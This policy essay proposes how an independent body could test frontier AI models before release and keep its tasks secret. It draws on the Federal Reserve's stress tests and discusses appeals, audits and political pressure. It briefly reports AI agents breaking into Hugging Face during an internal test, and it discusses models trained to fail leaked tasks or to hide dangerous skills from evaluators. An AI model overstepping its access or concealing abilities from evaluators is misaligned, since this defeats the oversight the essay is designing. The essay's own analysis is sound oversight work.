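A rule that applies only when a model is released doesn't cover internal deployment. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and a rule about releasing models to customers would not have stopped them. The evaluation body should therefore do some of its testing before a developer's staff start using a model for real work. OpenAI already reviews its models at that point, so an outside test wouldn't require a new stage. Anthropic's June proposal is weaker here because it would have developers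 report on their riskier internal models every six months, by which time staff may have used a model for months.

Updates are another gap. Anthropic proposes that developers publish new test results when a model is "materially" more capable than any they have deployed before, or has materially weaker safeguards. The safeguards rule is valuable because loosening a filter can quickly make an old model dangerous. But a developer could avoid the capability rule by releasing a series of small updates. If a 5-point rise in the score counts as material, five updates of 3 points each would add 15 points without requiring a new test. The rule should compare each update with the last version that the body tested.

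If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, the body has to judge the model as if it had no safeguards, and a staged release or a recall won't help. A law could reasonably set a lower threshold for blocking the release of these models, although that would hurt researchers and small companies that depend on them.

Foreign models limit what any national release gate can achieve. The Chinese developer DeepSeek said in April that its open model V4 was three to six months behind the leading models. If that gap persists, an American gate might delay attackers' access to a dangerous ability by only a few months. A government can stop companies from selling a foreign model or running it on domestic servers, but it can't stop people from downloading it. The Chinese model Kimi K2.7 was among the models that found the flaws described in the Amazon report, so suspending Fable did very little to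 stop an attacker from finding them.

Delaying a release by a few months can still help a lot if defenders use the time to fix vulnerable software. Without an agreement with China, a short delay helps much less against biological weapons, because new defences take years.

### Should the gate be binding?

Competition is the best argument for a binding gate. Anthropic's policy says that if one developer paused for safety while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic therefore won't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations by itself. It thinks the best solution is for third parties to judge all leading developers' safety arguments. A binding gate would let a careful company delay a release without falling behind less careful competitors, at least those the law covers.

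Developers sometimes delay a release voluntarily. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's own standards. But OpenAI was able to wait partly because it already had a very strong model on the market, and a company that had fallen behind would find waiting much harder.

Opponents of a gate object first to the delay. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some people in the industry wanted the government to have access to a model for 14 days, but Trump settled on 30. Delay can also make people less safe. The June suspension took Mythos away from the cyber defenders it was meant for, and the first of them waited two weeks to get it back. A good law would let vetted defenders use a model during a hold and end the hold automatically at the deadline. That would answer much of the objection, although the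 deadline has to be long enough for a real test.

A gate could also protect the companies that are already ahead. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in June for a power to block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse the company of trying to lock in its own dominance. Anthropic would apply its rules only to developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A company that spends that much could easily afford a test costing a few million dollars. But a small company with a dangerous model would be exempt. Anthropic says it may make sense to add a threshold based on ability later. An inexpensive test that is free for small developers would be better than exempting them.

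Political misuse is the most serious objection. The government singled out Anthropic a few months after the Department of War had labelled the company a supply chain risk, which led some people to suspect it was being targeted, according to Just Security. Secrecy makes such suspicions hard to dispel. Londoño (2026) argues in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* that if nobody can see the criteria, people may attribute approvals to cronyism and refusals to a grudge. He would keep secret only the details that could help an attacker.

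Anthropic's proposal protects against this by letting the agency act only on listed violations, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator or a finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own view of the danger. The agency might also have to persuade a court, and it would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard. These are good rules, but they would give a lot of power to whoever writes the evaluation, so the developer must not choose the evaluator. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess models for the government. These centres don't depend on developers for money, and the agencies would still make the final decision.

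The proposal is also weaker at blocking releases than it sounds. The main remedies are fines and a ban on releasing *further* models until the developer corrects the violation. The agency could restrict a model already in use only in extreme cases. A developer could therefore release a dangerous model first and argue about it afterwards, which isn't good enough if the harm is irreversible.

The events of June also weaken the case for having no gate. Trump's order of 2 June, in the Federal Register, authorised no mandatory licensing, yet ten days later his government used a different power to force a model off the market. Without a licensing law, politicians evidently still intervene in release decisions, but they improvise, with no published criteria or deadline. A new law alone wouldn't fix this, because officials who disliked a test result could still use export controls. Congress would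 have to say that the new process replaces the old powers for models that have passed, except in an emergency that the government has to justify to a court within days.

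## Who checks a body whose tests are secret?

Suppose the evaluation body finds that Heron is over the limit for cyberattacks, and the regulator refuses to let Larkfield release it. Larkfield can't see the tasks that counted against Heron, so it can't tell whether the model is dangerous or the body made a mistake. If the regulator approves Heron instead, the public can't tell a sound approval from a favour to a well-connected company. FrontierMath's hidden errors showed that mistakes are possible, so someone outside the body has to be able to find them.

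### Is the US government right to keep its framework secret?

Londoño, of the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the unpublished US framework for cyber tests defeats its own purpose. He thinks the point of testing is to give the public a second opinion on a developer's safety claims. Outside researchers can't check the work because they don't know who the evaluators are or what they assume. He also asks whether a developer that made a false safety claim would still be liable for the resulting damage if the government had approved its model. A published report would help a court decide by showing what the government had checked.

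Some of the secrecy is easy to defend, and Londoño himself would withhold details that could help an attacker. Developers may also share more about a model if they expect the findings to stay private. But neither is a reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one, which Londoño would publish. Even with the criteria published, a developer would find it hard to train its model to score just below the threshold if it hadn't seen the tasks and got only coarse scores.

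The Federation of American Scientists worries more that nobody can catch the NSA's errors, so it wants federally funded research centres, which already have the secure buildings the work requires, to act as outside assessors. NIST would separately publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners". But the centres depend on the government, so they would be a better check on the NSA's competence than on political pressure.

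### The Federal Reserve's secret models

The best precedent is the stress test that the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, has run on large banks since the 2008 financial crisis. Each year the Fed describes an imaginary recession and estimates how it would affect each bank's capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. A bank that would lose more has to hold more capital. The Fed published the scenario in advance and the results for each bank, but withheld many details of the models it used. It now uses 21 models, according to its *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025).

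The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Disclosure of the Models* (2019) explains why the Fed didn't publish its stress test models in full. Banks could rearrange their business to get a better result without becoming safer. If they all bought the assets that did well in the models, a single shock could hurt them all. They might also copy the Fed's models instead of building their own, and so miss risks that only they face. One commenter cited a study of the regulator that oversaw Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the mortgage companies that the government had to take over in 2008. The commenter said that regulator's stress test was ineffective because its model had been fully disclosed.

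As a compromise, the Fed published the key equations and variables, the loss rates for groups of similar loans, and invented loan portfolios with the losses its models predicted for them. It started with corporate loans and credit cards, which made up about half of the loan losses projected in the previous year's test (Federal Reserve, 2019). An AI evaluation body could do something similar by publishing invented tasks along with several older models' scores on them. The Fed also had a policy of telling banks nothing about the test that it didn't tell the public.

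The banks wanted more disclosure, and in December 2024 industry groups sued the Fed, claiming that it was violating due process and the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally requires US agencies to publish proposed rules and consider comments on them. Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency* quotes their complaint that secrecy had caused unnecessary swings in capital requirements and made credit more expensive. That same month, the Fed announced that it would open up its models, and the two sides later paused the case, as *Fed agrees to unveil stress-test models in transparency U-turn* reported.

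In October 2025 the Fed published the models' equations, variables, coefficients and limitations. It also proposed taking public comments every year on the imaginary recession and on any important change to the models. It argued that outside experts would improve the models and that banks could plan better. The Fed adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). On 3 December the bank groups told the court they were dropping their case (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*). The dispute seems to have ended without a ruling on whether the secrecy was legal.

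### Will banks shape themselves to the test?

Michael Barr, who used to lead the Fed's bank supervision, voted against both the proposal and the final rules. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) predicts that banks will move into assets whose risks the published models underestimate. They may also buy temporary hedges, or insurance against losses, that improve their test results but that they couldn't maintain in a real crisis. He expects the public comments to push capital requirements down, because banks will object to assumptions that raise them and ignore those that lower them. If disclosure turns out to be a mistake, the Fed can't undo it until the models have changed substantially.

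Barr says the Fed's new models of losses would have raised banks' projected capital by about $115 billion in a recent test. This increase doesn't measure the effect of disclosure, because the Fed chose those changes before it received any comments. The Fed also expected a new model of banks' revenue to offset most of the increase, though Barr doubted the offset would last.

His warning that public comments would slow the test down already has some support. In February the Federal Reserve (2026) kept banks' existing capital requirements until 2027 so that it could first consider comments on the models. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, objected that this left the requirements out of date.

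The Fed expects the new rules to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing the total, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*. It will also test banks with large trading businesses against two different market shocks and count the one that causes the bigger loss. A hedge against one shock may not help with the other. An AI evaluation body could similarly run a model with two different harnesses and count the more worrying result. It's too early to know how much gaming the new rules will cause.

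### Where the comparison fails

Banks and AI developers both have good reason to adapt to whatever they learn about a test, and developers would probably comment on a published test as one-sidedly as banks do. But disclosure would damage an AI test far more. A bank that knows the Fed's formula still has to buy or sell real assets to exploit it, which sometimes makes the bank safer. Larkfield could train Heron to fail leaked tasks without making it any less dangerous. Leaked tasks might also help someone build a weapon, which an equation for loan losses can't do.

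On the other hand, a refusal would hurt an AI developer more than a bad result hurts a bank. A bank that does badly has to hold more capital but stays open, while Larkfield can't sell its product. A binding AI test would therefore invite a lawsuit like the banks'. The American cyber tests have probably avoided one by being voluntary. The law that creates the evaluation body should explicitly protect the tasks from disclosure and give developers other ways to challenge a result.

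An evaluation body also gets less feedback than the Fed, which can compare its models with what happens in a real recession. If a regulator blocks Heron, nobody will find out how much harm it would have done.

### Who should see what?

Kalkar and colleagues propose five levels of reporting. The full record would go to the company, the evaluators' supervisor and, if the company had to fix something, a regulator or court. People settling a dispute would get the parts relevant to it, and businesses that use a model would get the findings about their own use. Standards bodies and policymakers would get anonymized trends across many evaluations. The public would get a formal statement of what the evaluators tested, the overall result and its limits.

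For secret tests, this gives the developer too much, because the full record could include the tasks. A version for the evaluation body might look like this:

| Recipient | What it gets | What it doesn't get |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | Results by field in broad bands, a general account of what the model did, and invented tasks of the same kind | Real tasks, answers and exact scores |
| **Regulator** | Exact scores, margins of error and the developer's reply | Tasks, unless a decision depends on them |
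| **Review panel** | Everything | Nothing withheld |
| **Public** | Whether the model met the criterion, how the body tested it and what the body didn't test | Tasks, exact scores and anything useful to an attacker |

Publishing results may be less risky than it seems. The Federal Reserve found that publishing each bank's estimated losses from the first stress test in 2009 increased confidence, though many analysts had warned beforehand that it would destabilise the banks.

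The body should also publish its methods, its thresholds and, as far as it can, its error rates. It can report how many tasks reviewers found faulty, how often a repeated evaluation gave a different result, and how often evaluators found a dangerous skill that someone had deliberately hidden in a model. At two hidden-skill exercises a year, collecting ten results would take five years. If evaluators found the skill in nine of the ten, their true success rate could be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. The body should publish that range, because a reader who sees only "90%" will trust the test too much.

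### How could a developer challenge a result?

Larkfield could ask a review panel to examine the tasks on its behalf. The members would have security clearances and no stake in any developer. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a panel of evaluators who had no part in the original work. The administrator of the industry-funded pool that pays for evaluations would choose the panel and pay it from the pool's reserve.

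Larkfield would explain what it thinks went wrong, for example that some tasks had loopholes. The panel would read the tasks and Heron's attempts, discard the faulty tasks and recalculate the score. Suppose the limit is 60% and Heron solved 272 of 400 tasks, or 68%. The panel discards 30 tasks, of which Heron had solved 28. Heron's score falls to 66%, still over the limit. The panel can tell Larkfield that its complaint was partly right but didn't change the outcome, without revealing any of the tasks.

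Larkfield could also appeal for a test on fresh tasks from the body's reserve. This would be fair to a developer that suspects the original set was unusual, but it would use up tasks and give the developer another chance to pass by luck. A model that would solve 62% of all such tasks has about a 20% chance of scoring below 60% on any set of 400. If each appeal replaced the previous result, three appeals would give the model about an even chance of passing. The body should therefore allow one appeal per checkpoint and combine the old and new results.

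If Larkfield wants to fix Heron rather than dispute the result, Kalkar and colleagues would have the evaluators retest it and check that the fix hasn't caused new problems. Any remaining disagreement would stay visible in the record.

A court could review the refusal in a closed session. When the British government relies on secret evidence in court, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate can see the evidence and argue for the person affected, but generally can't discuss it with them afterwards. Larkfield could have a similar lawyer, helped by a cleared technical expert. Judges are well placed to notice if officials changed the criterion after seeing the results, but they should let the panel judge the quality of a chemistry question.

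### Finding mistakes that nobody appeals

Barr's ratchet also applies to appeals, because a developer will challenge a refusal but not a pass. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, appeals could clear the 90 the test wrongly flagged, but they wouldn't catch the 20 dangerous ones it missed. The body therefore also needs checks that don't depend on a complaint.

The repeat checks by a second team, suggested earlier, are one example. The panel should randomly choose which evaluations to repeat after the first team has submitted its report, and include models that passed easily. If the second team repeats 80 of 400 tasks on the same checkpoint, a difference of up to about 15 points between the teams could be due to chance, so a partial repeat would reveal only large errors. To find smaller ones, the team would have to repeat all 400 tasks, which reduces that margin to about 7 points.

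The second team should also think differently from the first. Kalkar and colleagues cite research warning that people in this small field often share ideas about which AI risks matter. Two teams with the same ideas could easily overlook the same danger, so the second might come from a weapons laboratory or another country's institute.

The legislature's auditors can examine the whole institution. In 2014 the chairman of a House committee asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, to review the Fed's stress tests. According to the law firm Orrick (2016), the GAO analysed the Fed's internal policies, interviewed Fed staff and officials at 19 banking institutions, and made 15 recommendations. It found that the Fed hadn't analysed how its modelling decisions affected the overall results. An AI evaluation body could easily make the same mistake by checking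 each task carefully without asking how uncertain the final judgment is.

American Banker's *GAO All But Endorses Fed Stress Tests, Dashing Industry Hopes* reported that the audit largely endorsed the tests, which disappointed banks that wanted more openness. The GAO found that by March 2020, more than three years later, the Fed still hadn't fully carried out five of the recommendations. Auditors can therefore find a serious weakness in a secret system but be unable to get it fixed. The law should require the evaluation body to answer each recommendation by a deadline. The auditors would also need specialist help to judge the test tasks. Truong and colleagues point out that outside testing experts already monitor how the SAT's secret questions perform.

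Finally, the body could release old tests after a fixed period, such as three years, unless the panel decides a task is still dangerous or in use. Without a deadline, an agency can always find a reason to wait, and NIST often keeps its face recognition data secret even after a test has ended. Evaluators also have a good reason to write their questions carefully if they know outsiders will eventually read them.

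### Pressure from developers and politicians

Developers can capture an evaluation body gradually, through friendships, job prospects and control over access to their models. They also have more time and money than anyone else to comment on its methods. Besides the rules on pay and careers, the body should publish a log of its meetings with developers and pay independent experts to comment on proposed changes. The review panel should include people from outside AI, such as statisticians and aviation safety engineers.

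Political pressure can work much faster. A minister may want a quick approval for a national champion, or a reason to punish a company that has criticised the government. The body should therefore set its criterion before testing and publish a hash of its findings before any minister sees them, so that any later change can be detected. It should send its report to the legislature and the minister at the same time. Ministers should have to give any instructions in writing, and the body should publish them within a fixed period. Under such a rule, officials would have found it harder to quietly tell CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations.

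Safeguards against pressure from developers can increase pressure from politicians, and vice versa. Moving the body into a ministry makes it less dependent on developers but gives politicians more control. Letting rival developers inspect each other's results would help expose political favouritism, but it would also give the industry more influence and reveal trade secrets. A legislature should therefore check which kind of pressure each safeguard reduces and whether it increases the other.

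### What to publish after every evaluation

The body could publish the following without weakening its tests:

- the exact version of the model, and when the body received it and finished testing;
- which dangers it tested for, how many tasks it used and which dangers it left out;
- the criterion, and whether the model was above it, below it or too close to call;
- the access, safeguards, tools and computing budget during the test;
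- who ran the test, who paid, and any conflicts of interest;
- a hash of the test file and another of the full report;
- how many tasks the developer disputed indirectly or the panel rejected, and whether this changed the result;
- any access the developer refused, and whether its redactions affect the conclusions.
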